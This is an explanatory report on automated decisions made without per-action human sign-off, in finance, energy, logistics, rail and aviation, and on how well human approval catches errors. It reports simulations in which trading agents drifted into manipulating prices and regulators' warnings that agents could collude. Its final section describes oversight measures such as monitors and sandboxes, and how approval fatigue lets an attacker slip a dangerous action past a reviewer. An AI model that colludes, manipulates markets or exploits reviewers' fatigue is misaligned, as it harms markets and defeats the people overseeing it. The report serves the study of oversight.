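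Large American firms appear equally cautious. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relays a *Financial Times* report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself (*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, 2026). But JPMorgan has used a reinforcement learning program to execute share orders since 2017, so a person or another program may choose what to buy while a learned model decides how to buy it.

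Firms may also depend on AI in ways that approving each trade doesn't address. In the 2026 survey, three companies accounted for 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships, so one faulty update could affect several trading firms at once. Only 24% of firms said they understood their outside suppliers' AI systems in depth, according to 凤凰网, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances.

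### What if AI agents traded with each other?

Regulators' concern about AI in markets has grown faster than its use. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, he was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the committee still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. The committee also warned that harm could arise even if every agent did what its owner intended.

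The evidence comes mostly from simulations. In one by researchers at the Wharton School, described by 凤凰网, trading programs that never communicated gradually settled into manipulating prices by responding to one another. European Central Bank research found that language-model agents were less coordinated but harder to predict than agents trained by reinforcement learning, according to dig.watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance*. Less coordination should reduce the danger of everyone selling at once, but unpredictable agents make it harder to choose in advance the limits that trading depends on.

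The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) is building a simulated market to test this further. It compares portfolio managers that follow fixed rules with ones based on language models, and looks for the conditions that make their decisions more alike. The Bank of England and Germany's central bank are partners.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, expects such work to show whether markets need new safeguards. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) described trading firms as using autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but thought this could change quickly. She considers it "unlikely to be realistic" to require a human in the loop for every action by an agent. One alternative is a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Existing halts respond to prices, and this would extend them to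 the behaviour of the software. Regulators would first need a way to tell which orders came from a faulty model.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups. International guidance is more general. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, has drawn up 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, including testing and management oversight. In October 2024, the IMF suggested that regulators review trading halts and the deposits that traders must post. It found that AI featured in more than half of patent applications for algorithmic trading each year since 2020, up from 19% in 2017. Patents show what companies are working on, which may be well ahead of what they let their software do.

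### Trading electricity

Automated trading also affects the physical grid. In most of Europe, power companies submit offers by noon for the following day, and a shared algorithm sets prices and selects which offers to accept. Companies then keep trading as forecasts change, and in Germany they can do so until five minutes before delivery. If a wind forecast drops by 100 megawatts, a program can buy the missing power within seconds, without a trader approving the purchase. Battery owners also use bidding software in this kind of market.

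These trades become schedules that the companies are supposed to follow. On 23 November 2023, the Norwegian company Kinect Energy mistakenly offered to sell more than 5,000 megawatts in Finland for the next day, roughly half of what the country uses. The auction accepted the offer, although the power didn't exist. Prices fell to the market's floor of −€500 per megawatt-hour and stayed there for hours, so some customers earned money by using more electricity while supply was overstated.

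Traders had until shortly before delivery to close the gap, and the grid operator would have had to cover any remainder from its reserves. A stock exchange can cancel a mistaken trade that afternoon, but nobody can take back electricity that customers have used. If a large trading error reaches delivery, the grid is short of power, and automatic generation control and the frequency relays have to respond.

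EU rules revised in 2024 require companies that trade energy by algorithm to test their systems, limit their orders and notify regulators. Like the rules for share trading, they require controls on the program rather than a person's approval of each trade.

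## Which decisions in transport and logistics run without a person's sign-off?

Supermarkets use software to order much of their stock, and no employee reviews the orders first. Automation is less consistent in the movement of goods and people. Software steers warehouse robots and can override a driver to stop a train, but a person still clears each airliner for takeoff.

### Automatic reordering

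A large retailer's computers subtract every sale at the till from a record of what is in stock. When the record for a product falls to a set level, the reorder point, software orders more. A textbook version of the calculation is:

reorder point = (average daily sales × delivery time in days) + safety stock

safety stock = z × σ × √(delivery time in days)

Here σ is the standard deviation of daily sales, a measure of how much they vary, and z depends on how rarely the shop is willing to run out. Suppose a shop sells 20 packs of pasta a day on average, with a standard deviation of 6, and deliveries take two days. If the shop wants to avoid running out in 98% of those two-day waits, z is about 2.05. The safety stock is then 2.05 × 6 × √2, or about 17 packs, and the software places an order when 57 are left.

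A person chose the product, the supplier and the 98% figure, and the software then repeats the calculation for thousands of products. Newer systems replace the average with a forecast that accounts for weather, holidays and promotions. In 2017 the German retailer Otto was already letting such a system buy about 200,000 items a month from other brands without human approval. Ordering software usually has less freedom than the AI agents that shop for consumers, because people have already chosen the product range and negotiated the prices.

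It is mostly shop staff who keep the stock record accurate. If thieves take the last 60 packs of pasta, the record still shows 60. With no packs left to sell, no sale lowers that number, so the software never reorders. Nicole DeHoratius and Ananth Raman checked nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 shops of one retailer and found 65% of them wrong. That figure includes records that were off by a single item, so the share with errors large enough to affect reordering is smaller.

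Some retailers let managers change the orders that software proposes. Karel van Donselaar and colleagues studied this in five European supermarkets, using data on 19,417 combinations of product and shop. Managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quiet ones. These changes corrected for the cost of filling shelves, which the software's designers had left out.

### Warehouse robots

In many Amazon warehouses, robots carry shelves of goods to the workers. Software chooses which shelf to take an item from, which robot will fetch the shelf and which route the robot will take, and it keeps other robots off that stretch of floor. Amazon announced in July 2025 that a new AI model for directing the fleet would cut travel time by about 10%. It also announced that it had deployed its millionth robot, and people could not approve routes for that many machines one at a time.

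People still pick and pack most items and clear jams. A technician who has to walk onto the robots' floor can wear a vest that makes nearby robots slow down or steer away. Fences and the robots' modest speed reduce the harm from a bad route but do not eliminate it. In July 2021, three robots collided at a warehouse of the British online grocer Ocado and started a fire. Ocado put the damage at less than 1% of the grid the robots run on, but the site stopped taking orders for several days.

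### Container terminals

At a container terminal, software picks a place in the yard for each container, ideally one where it won't end up beneath a container that leaves later, and assigns a crane and a vehicle to move it. At the most automated terminals, such as some in Rotterdam, driverless vehicles carry containers from the quay and unmanned cranes stack them.

Human planners decide how to load each ship, usually with software that proposes a plan. Crane operators lift containers on and off the ship, some from the cab and some from an office with camera screens. When a yard crane lowers a container onto a lorry, an operator often takes over for the last few metres because the driver may be standing nearby. Dockworkers fasten containers on deck by hand.

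The US Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found in 2024 that all ten of the country's largest container ports used some automation, with mixed effects. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. The dockworkers' contract on the US East and Gulf coasts bars fully automated equipment until September 2030.

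Even terminals with a driver in every cab depend on software to direct the drivers. In July 2023, ransomware disabled the terminal system at Nagoya, Japan's busiest port by cargo volume, and container handling stopped for more than two days.

### When UNFI's ordering systems stopped

United Natural Foods (UNFI), the biggest supplier to the American grocery chain Whole Foods, detected intruders in its systems on 5 June 2025. It took the systems that manage customers' orders offline, The Record reported from an SEC filing. UNFI's warehouses still held food, and the shops' software may have kept calculating what to reorder, but the shops could not send orders to the warehouses in the normal way. Grantham-Philips (2025), in *Cyberattack on Whole Foods supplier that left store shelves bare*, photographed empty shelves at a Whole Foods in New York City on 10 June.

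UNFI's staff served customers manually while its systems were down, according to Grocery Dive. The main ordering platform was back within ten days, and most distribution had resumed by late June. Distribution Strategy puts the lost sales at $350 million to $400 million, and the cost of extra labour, spoiled food and inefficient workarounds at another $20 million.

UNFI normally sells about $600 million of goods a week, so it lost the equivalent of four or five days' sales over roughly three weeks. Staff evidently kept most of the food moving. The totals combine the first few days, when the shortfall was probably much worse, with the recovery.

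### Trains that brake by themselves

A fast train needs so much distance to stop that a driver who brakes only after seeing an obstacle usually brakes too late. The braking distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. At 200 kilometres an hour (55.6 metres a second) and a deceleration of 0.7 metres per second squared, it is about 2.2 kilometres.

In modern train protection, an onboard computer receives the distance to the next point where the train must stop and continuously calculates the highest speed from which it could still stop in time. That speed is √(2ad), where a is the train's deceleration under braking and d is the distance left. With 1,000 metres to go, it is about 135 kilometres an hour. If the train is still travelling at 150, the computer applies the brakes. Real systems warn the driver first and add margins for gradients and slippery rails.

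In September 2008, a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal while its driver was texting. It hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress responded by requiring automatic braking, which since the end of 2020 has covered all of the nearly 58,000 miles of railway where it is required. The system brakes only for dangers in its data, so it will not stop a train for a car stuck on a level crossing unless a detector there reports it.

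Signallers decide which train goes first at a junction, but at many large control centres, software sets the routes from the timetable and signallers step in when trains run late. In both cases, a separate safety system called an interlocking blocks any route that conflicts with another train's.

Metros go further, and the industry sorts them into four grades:

| Grade of automation | What software does | Staff on the train |
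|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brakes if the driver goes too fast or passes a stop signal | Driver |
| 2 | Drives between stations | Driver, who usually works the doors and starts the train |
| 3 | Drives the train and sets off from stations | Attendant, who can take over |
| 4 | Drives, works the doors and handles routine faults | None needed |

Line 14 of the Paris metro has run without drivers, at grade 4, since it opened in 1998. Staff in its control centre add trains when platforms fill up, talk to passengers and decide what to do after a breakdown. Freight railways have been slower to remove drivers, but the mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless iron ore trains more than two kilometres long across Western Australia, supervised from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away.

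Much of these railways' safety comes from fences, platform doors or having hardly any people nearby. The remaining risk is a fault that the designers overlooked. On 1 June 2019, a driverless train in Yokohama set off backwards from a terminus and hit the buffers about 25 metres behind it, injuring more than a dozen passengers. A broken wire had kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors, and the train's safeguards did not check for movement the wrong way. A supervisor watching a screen could hardly have reacted in time.

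### Driverless trucks in late 2026

A driverless truck has to respond to other road users, because motorways have nothing like the platform doors that separate people from trains. The American company Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston without a human driver in the spring of 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the request of the truck's manufacturer, although the software still did the driving.

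Aurora's fleet was small in 2026 but about to grow. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora's autonomous vehicles had covered 440,000 miles by June, and that the haulage company Hirschbach had agreed to buy 500 trucks with Aurora's system. Roush, which fits the equipment, aimed to be equipping trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

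Aurora's competitors were further behind on public roads. Kodiak already ran driverless trucks on private roads in the Texas oilfields, but in September it had not started driverless long-haul service. It described its safety case, the structured argument that the trucks are safe enough, as 93% complete and planned to launch by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). Volvo and its partners started a service in Texas, FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported in October. In August, California issued Aurora and Kodiak its first permits for testing autonomous trucks. The Teamsters union had sued to overturn the rules days earlier, according to Popa's *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (2026).

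A driverless truck's software decides when to brake, change lanes or pull over. People approve the routes and the conditions in which the truck may drive, inspect it before it leaves, and respond from a remote centre when its software requests guidance. At Aurora, remote staff can tell a truck that it may pass a blocked lane, but they cannot steer it, so its software remains in control if the connection is lost.

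Aurora's 440,000 miles are too few to show whether its trucks are safer than human drivers. Large trucks in the United States are involved in a fatal crash roughly once every 60 million miles, so human-driven trucks would very probably have had no fatal crash over the same distance either.

### Collision commands that pilots must follow

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance computer, usually a version of TCAS (traffic alert and collision avoidance system), which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and estimates when they will be closest. At cruising height, TCAS issues its command about 35 seconds before the closest point. Two airliners flying straight at each other, each at 900 kilometres an hour, would then be 17.5 kilometres apart. The two computers coordinate their commands so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. Pilots should respond within about five seconds.

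International rules require pilots to obey a command from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, even if an air traffic controller has told them to do the opposite, unless obeying would endanger the aircraft. Once the pilot reports a TCAS command, the controller must stop giving that aircraft instructions.

The rules on whether pilots should follow the controller or their collision-avoidance system (TCAS) were less clear on 1 July 2002, when a Russian airliner and a cargo plane were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller noticed late and told the airliner to descend. Seconds later the airliner's TCAS ordered a climb, but its crew kept descending. The cargo plane's crew were also descending, as their own TCAS had ordered. The planes collided, killing all 71 people on board.

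Either instruction would probably have worked if both crews had followed the same source. TCAS is the better source to follow because it measures the distance between the aircraft every second and coordinates its instructions with the other aircraft's system, while the controller may not know what either system has instructed. The autopilot can fly the manoeuvre on some newer Airbus models, while on other aircraft a pilot flies it but has almost no discretion over the decision.

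### Air traffic control

Controllers try to keep aircraft far enough apart that TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, isn't needed. A controller clears each flight to take off, change altitude and land, and the pilot reads the instruction back. Software warns of conflicts and predicts aircraft positions some minutes ahead, but it doesn't issue clearances. Controllers now send some clearances to the cockpit as text instead of speech.

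When too many flights are heading for the same airspace in Europe, specialists agree with Eurocontrol, which manages traffic flow across the continent, on how many can enter per hour. Eurocontrol's computers then give each flight a take-off slot, and nobody signs off on the individual delays.

Controllers also depend on automation for the information behind each clearance. They learn which aircraft are coming, at what height and by which route, mostly from flight plans that software has processed.

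### The UK flight-plan failure of 28 August 2023

NATS, which runs most of Britain's air traffic control, lost that software on a busy public holiday. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) reconstructs what happened after a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris arrived at 8:32 am:

1. The plan was valid. Its list of waypoints, the named points along a route, included DVL, the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
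2. Eurocontrol added further waypoints, as it routinely does. They included Deauville in France, whose code is also DVL.
3. NATS's software found where the flight would enter UK airspace and searched for the point where it would leave. It rejected two candidates because the airline's original plan didn't list them.
4. The third candidate was Deauville. The software found DVL in the original plan and accepted it, although that entry meant Devil's Lake.
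5. The aircraft now appeared to leave UK airspace long before entering it. The software recognised that this made no sense and disconnected itself, as designed, to keep corrupt data away from controllers.
6. The backup system took over, received the same plan, ran the same code and disconnected itself too.

All this took about 20 seconds. The software had processed more than 15 million flight plans without meeting this combination.

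Staff began typing in flight data by hand. The software handled 700 to 800 plans in a typical busy hour, while people at the control centre's seven terminals could manage about 60. Controllers still had flight data at first, because their system held it for the next four hours. But the data became outdated as flights changed height or route, so staff spent most of their effort updating the data for aircraft already in the air, and NATS had Eurocontrol limit departures.

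| Local time | What changed |
|---|---|
| 11:00 | Limit of 360 flights an hour across UK airspace |
| 12:30 | Limit cut to 60 |
| 13:00 | Limit cut to 30 |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumed |
| 15:24 | NATS began easing the limits |
| 18:03 | All limits lifted |

Restarting the software didn't help because the flight plan that had shut the systems down stayed at the front of the queue. Each time the systems reconnected, they processed it and shut down again, so engineers had to remove it from the queue. The engineer qualified to do a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. NATS waited more than four hours before calling the software's supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, which estimated that it found the solution within 30 minutes.

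NATS told the inquiry panel that shutting down was the safest response because the software could not determine whether one plan was bad or many. The panel thought the software should have been designed to set the problem plan aside. Later tests weakened NATS's argument. In June 2024, NATS found that the 2018 version of the software would have passed the plan to staff and continued processing the rest. The supplier had left out the necessary check when it rewrote the program in 2021.

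NATS estimated that manual entry could reach 80% of the software's capacity only with about 200 extra staff for the seven busiest months, which would cost £10.75 million a year and introduce more errors. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million, about seven to nine times the annual cost of the extra staff. The panel accepted that hiring on this scale was not justified but asked NATS to look for cheaper ways to keep flights moving.

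The Civil Aviation Authority's panel found no reports of safety incidents caused directly by the failure. Controllers still had to approve every aircraft throughout, but without the software they could safely approve far fewer.

### The US grounding of 13 November 2026

American controllers lost part of their radar and radio at about 3:30 pm Eastern time on 13 November 2026, when a flood of data on the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) network disrupted 17 of its 22 en-route control centres. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The FAA stopped departures nationwide until 8:15 pm.

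People made the decision to ground flights nationwide. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* says they did so "out of an abundance of caution". Some radar feeds and radio frequencies still worked, and all of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the grounding. *FAA Orders Ground Stop For All Flights Across The U.S* (Altman and Rogoway, 2026) reports that only two earlier events had halted flights across the country, a fault in a pilot alert system in January 2023 and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

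The FAA said at the time that it had "no indication that this was a cyberattack". It traced the excess traffic to a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites. The FAA then switched off the broadcast function on the routers there and on about 60 similar routers elsewhere.

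The companies and the government disagree about why the router caused so much trouble. The router's maker said in November that the device had worked as the installer configured it. On 30 November L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre (Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). FAA head Bryan Bedford said a contractor had accidentally caused the failure while trying to fix a network problem (Chappell (2026), in *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*).

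On 2 December the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, told senators that L3Harris had configured the router wrongly and monitored the network poorly, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). Duffy conceded that the FAA should have supervised the contractor better. His department has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris, including what the company disclosed about testing before the installation.

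## When a person does approve, how much does the approval catch?

An approval stops a mistake only if the person has enough time, accurate information, the skill to recognise the mistake and the authority to refuse. If any of these is missing, the approval may be a formality. A PJM dispatcher with about two minutes to review instructions for a whole fleet of power plants has the skill and authority, but not the time to check each plant.

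Companies rarely publish how often their staff reject an action, or how many of the rejected actions were mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from experiments and inquiries into approvals that failed. The inquiries probably make human checks look worse than they are, because a check that works seldom leads to an inquiry.

### Alarms and time

Alarms are a good way to gauge how much a person can handle, because engineers have set benchmarks for them. The American standard ISA-18.2 and the British guide EEMUA 191 both treat about one alarm every ten minutes as a comfortable average for one operator. ISA-18.2 sets the most an operator can manage over a long period at about two every ten minutes. More than ten in ten minutes is an alarm flood, and operators are likely to miss some of the alarms.

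Many plants have far exceeded these limits. Alarm engineers still quote the following figures from the 2000s, though some plants have since removed many unnecessary alarms.

| | Average alarms per ten minutes | Peak alarms in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| EEMUA 191 benchmark | 1 | 10 |
| Oil and gas | 6 | 220 |
| Petrochemicals | 9 | 180 |
| Power | 8 | 350 |

On 24 July 1994, two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Designers had given 87% of the refinery's alarms high priority, so the priorities did little to help the operators choose which to read first. Their screens also showed a closed valve as open. Liquid built up behind the valve and eventually escaped through the flare system.

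Grid operators have trouble with alarms too. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes simulator training at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for staff from four American utilities. Managing alarms was difficult, and rotating between workstations made it harder. The suggested remedies were consistent wording and a link from each alarm to a help file.

More time does not always make people more critical of a machine's advice, and a person can accept a recommendation without using most of the time available to review it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, calls earlier findings on time pressure inconsistent and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

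### Wrong advice from a machine

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that produced some of the clearest measurements of automation bias (over-reliance on a machine's output). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

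| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made 12 of the 40 wrong, a much higher error rate than a hospital would knowingly accept, so the results can't show how many errors a real product would cause. Rarer errors might do less harm in total, but radiologists might also be less prepared for them.

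Software that fails to flag a mistake can also make people more likely to miss it. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment, 120 senior medical students prescribed drugs for nine simulated patients. When the software's safety alerts were wrong, students missed 24.5% to 33.3% more prescribing errors than without software support, depending on how complex the task was and whether researchers interrupted them. Students also often followed false alerts.

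*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study, found that wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points across all participants and by 9.6 points among radiography students. These effects are much smaller than in the mammogram experiment. One possible reason is that participants gave a diagnosis before seeing any AI feedback, so they had their own opinion to compare it with.

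The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked data labels produced by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. An approval screen with one button for "accept" and a long form for "reject" would probably also make people less likely to reject an AI's mistakes.

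There is less evidence from control rooms. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) studied 92 participants in a simulated process control room, split into four groups, one of which had AI support. It examined whether operators' behaviour could predict a correct response to an alarm, rather than how often they accept bad advice. The medical results may not transfer directly, since a radiologist examines one image at a time while a plant operator follows hundreds of changing measurements.

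### Three approvals at Citigroup

Citigroup's three errors are unusually well documented because regulators and a court investigated two of them and journalists obtained internal documents about the third. All involved experienced staff using ordinary banking software.

#### A $444 billion basket of shares

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth nearly $7,700, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).

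The trader did check the total, but the field the trader relied on needed a price from an outside data feed, and the feed was down. The software used −1 as the price, so that field showed −58 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the trader saw the expected number and clicked "Execute". Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

A pop-up then showed 711 warnings, 18 at a time. Sixty-five were hard blocks that a trader could not override. The trader overrode the other 646 without having to scroll through them. Reading all 711 at two seconds each would have taken about 24 minutes. The warning about the basket's total size was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing price, its text was only that the software could not find the total.

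| Stage | What happened to the order |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the ordering software | Stopped $248 billion |
| Final confirmation screen | Showed about $196 billion; the trader clicked "OK" |
| Checks in the trading system | Blocked seven more orders, leaving $189 billion |
| Checks during trading | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |
| Trader's cancellation, about 14 minutes later | Stopped the rest, after sales of $1.4 billion |

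The confirmation screen gave the trader a second chance to catch the error. It showed a roughly correct figure for the order as entered, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, but the trader approved it anyway. The trader had already checked what appeared to be the total and dismissed hundreds of warnings, so another confirmation may not have seemed important.

Automatic controls stopped most of the order, and the trading algorithm limited the damage by spreading sales over the day. The staff monitoring trading did not raise the alarm in time. One desk, covering for colleagues on leave, received 284 alerts and did not escalate them. Another team's software filtered out most of the warnings it received, and the team sent an email about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

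The trader found the mistake while using a different system to check that a junior colleague had recorded a related trade. The system showed a large and growing position in European shares that should not have been there. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it about £62 million in total. Its London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket, although its New York desk had had one since 2013 that would have stopped the whole order.

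#### The Revlon payment

In August 2020, Citigroup sent about $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon when it meant to pay them $7.8 million of interest. To pay only the interest, staff had to enter the payment in the bank's loan software as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and then direct the principal (the amount originally borrowed) to an internal account.

Three people had to approve the transaction. A contractor in India entered it, a second contractor checked it, and a Citigroup manager in Delaware gave final approval. Court records show that all three believed they had kept the principal inside the bank by filling in one field, when they needed to fill in three. An on-screen warning that money would leave the bank did not include the amount. They expected the interest to leave, so the warning did not look wrong.

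If three reviewers each miss one error in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the same error only once in 1,000 times:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If all three reviewers misunderstand the software in the same way, the second and third reviews add almost nothing. Citigroup discovered the mistaken payment the next day. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and a trial judge ruled that they could keep it, but an appeals court reversed the decision in September 2022.

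#### An $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Fortune (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that a payments employee and the official assigned to check the transaction before processing both missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit went through. Staff reversed the credit several hours later.

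The two people who approved Citigroup's $81 trillion transaction missed the error, even though no bank could pay that amount. No money left the bank, and Citigroup told Lake (2025), in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, that it could not have made a payment of that size and that other controls would have stopped the money from leaving. This is plausible, since the amount was more than one and a half times the value of all the companies in the S&P 500. The bank had ten near misses of at least $1 billion that year, down from 13 the year before.

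The third employee in 2024 and the trader in 2022 each found an error by looking at its effect on other records, after an approval based on the original transaction had failed to catch it. In the Bangladesh Bank theft, the useful checks came from other institutions. A second person is therefore more likely to catch a mistake by using a separate source of information than by looking at the same screen as the first.

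### When the screen is wrong

On 14 August 2003, operators at the Ohio power company FirstEnergy had no alarms to tell them that their grid was failing. The alarm software had stopped working at about 14:14 with no sign of the fault, so the afternoon seemed quiet to the operators. Computer staff later learned that servers had failed, but they did not tell the operators that the alarms were not working.

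The first of three important high-voltage lines touched a tree and disconnected at 15:05. The other two had disconnected by 15:41. People at neighbouring companies phoned to report problems, but FirstEnergy's operators could not see matching alarms and discounted some of the calls. At about 15:42, almost an hour and a half after the alarms had failed, the operators began to realise that their computers were not updating. Disconnections began to spread uncontrollably shortly before 16:06, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

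The joint American and Canadian investigation concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron beforehand could have prevented the wider blackout. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to do this and, for most of the afternoon, enough time. Without working alarms, they didn't know it was necessary. If they had been required to confirm every few minutes that conditions were normal, they would probably have done so.

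False readings can also be deliberate. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz while showing operators readings that looked normal. The operators could have stopped the machines but saw no reason on their screens to do so. Outside analysts estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges.

More approvals would have done little against Stuxnet if every approver used the same false readings. An independent measurement, such as a gauge not connected to the same computers, offers better protection. At FirstEnergy, the phone calls were the independent source, and they were correct. Operators need to know when to believe such a source over their screens, which is difficult if the screens are usually right.

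### Authority to refuse

Formal authority to refuse may have little effect in practice if refusing is expensive. In July 1988, the Piper Alpha oil platform caught fire in the North Sea, and the disaster killed 167 people. Crews on two connected platforms could see the platform burning but did not immediately stop sending oil and gas into the shared pipelines. By most accounts, they did not believe they could shut down production without permission from shore.

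The person who approves each action may also have had no say in the decision to use the system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of military decisions, notes that senior leaders can cause an armed force to adopt a flawed AI system even if its operators are not prone to automation bias. An operator can then reject each bad recommendation but cannot switch to a better system.

Citigroup's trader had the opposite problem in 2022, being able to dismiss 646 warnings without anyone else's approval. A hard block makes the trader ask someone else. Such blocks are useful for actions that are almost never right, such as a $444 billion sale, but if they also stop many legitimate trades, staff will press for higher limits.

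### What human checks do catch

People reject some of what a machine recommends. In the 2025 experiment *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a computer aid advised people on which way to steer. They followed 75.3% of its correct recommendations and 56.6% of its wrong ones, so they rejected more than four in ten of the errors. Giving people more information about how the aid worked did not significantly change how often they followed wrong advice.

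Whether this is a useful check depends on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose a system proposes 10,000 actions, ten of them wrong, and a reviewer behaves like the people in that experiment:

| | Proposed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 10 | 10 × 43.4% ≈ 4 |
| Correct actions | 9,990 | 9,990 × 24.7% ≈ 2,468 |

The reviewer stops four mistakes and also about 2,500 correct actions. Real operators would probably reject far fewer correct actions once they learned that the system was nearly always right, but they would then probably miss more errors too. Stopping four errors could still be worth the wrong rejections if each error would cause an explosion, but not if the errors were in a warehouse robot's route.

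Professionals may also do better than the experiments suggest. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies in which experts did something close to their normal work found much weaker bias or none. The mammogram results are an exception, but the survey is a good reason not to assume that control-room operators are as easy to mislead as online workers.

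Training may also help. *What is Human in Judgment?* found a sample from the US Military Academy less susceptible to automation bias than the general public. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a 2026 experiment with 175 university students, suggests that simply telling people an AI makes mistakes reduces the bias they pick up from it.

A reviewer with good software can also do better than one without it. In the prescribing experiment, correct alerts reduced missed errors by 38% to 47%, more than wrong alerts increased them. Even with automation bias, those students would have made fewer errors overall using a tool that is right far more often than it is wrong.

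Another argument for keeping people involved is that they need practice to take over when automation fails. Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' tumour detection without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support arrived, but caution that research on such effects is at an early stage. The result supports keeping skills in use, but approving a machine's suggestions may not be enough practice for working without them, because the clinicians got worse even though they were still examining patients while the AI assisted them.

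Bengio, Clare and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether employees have become too dependent on AI. A bank could, for example, insert a harmless false payment into a review queue and see who notices. This would also give the bank a measured catch rate for its staff, which is missing from most of the public evidence.

### When people can't approve everything

The two main international reports on AI safety from 2026 both conclude that people cannot approve every action. The *International AI Safety Report* calls human oversight essential in some safety-critical uses, but says keeping a human in the loop is "often impractical". Some decisions are too fast or too numerous for a person to approve, as in a chat service with millions of users. People can also make their own errors, or trust the system too much to notice its errors.

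The report makes no policy recommendations, but it reviews other safeguards. Software can monitor an AI system's inputs, outputs and written reasoning, and stop it if something looks wrong. Sandboxing restricts what an agent can affect, for example by preventing it from changing files or posting to the internet. This protects a waterworks while an agent is only analysing its data, but it can't fully contain an agent that operates the pumps, which has to affect the outside world.

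Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, in the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, call approval of each action "impossible" as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions. They also describe approval fatigue, in which people who see many confirmation requests get used to them and start approving without looking. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have warned of the same problem. An attacker could exploit it by flooding a reviewer with requests or giving a dangerous action a harmless-looking summary.

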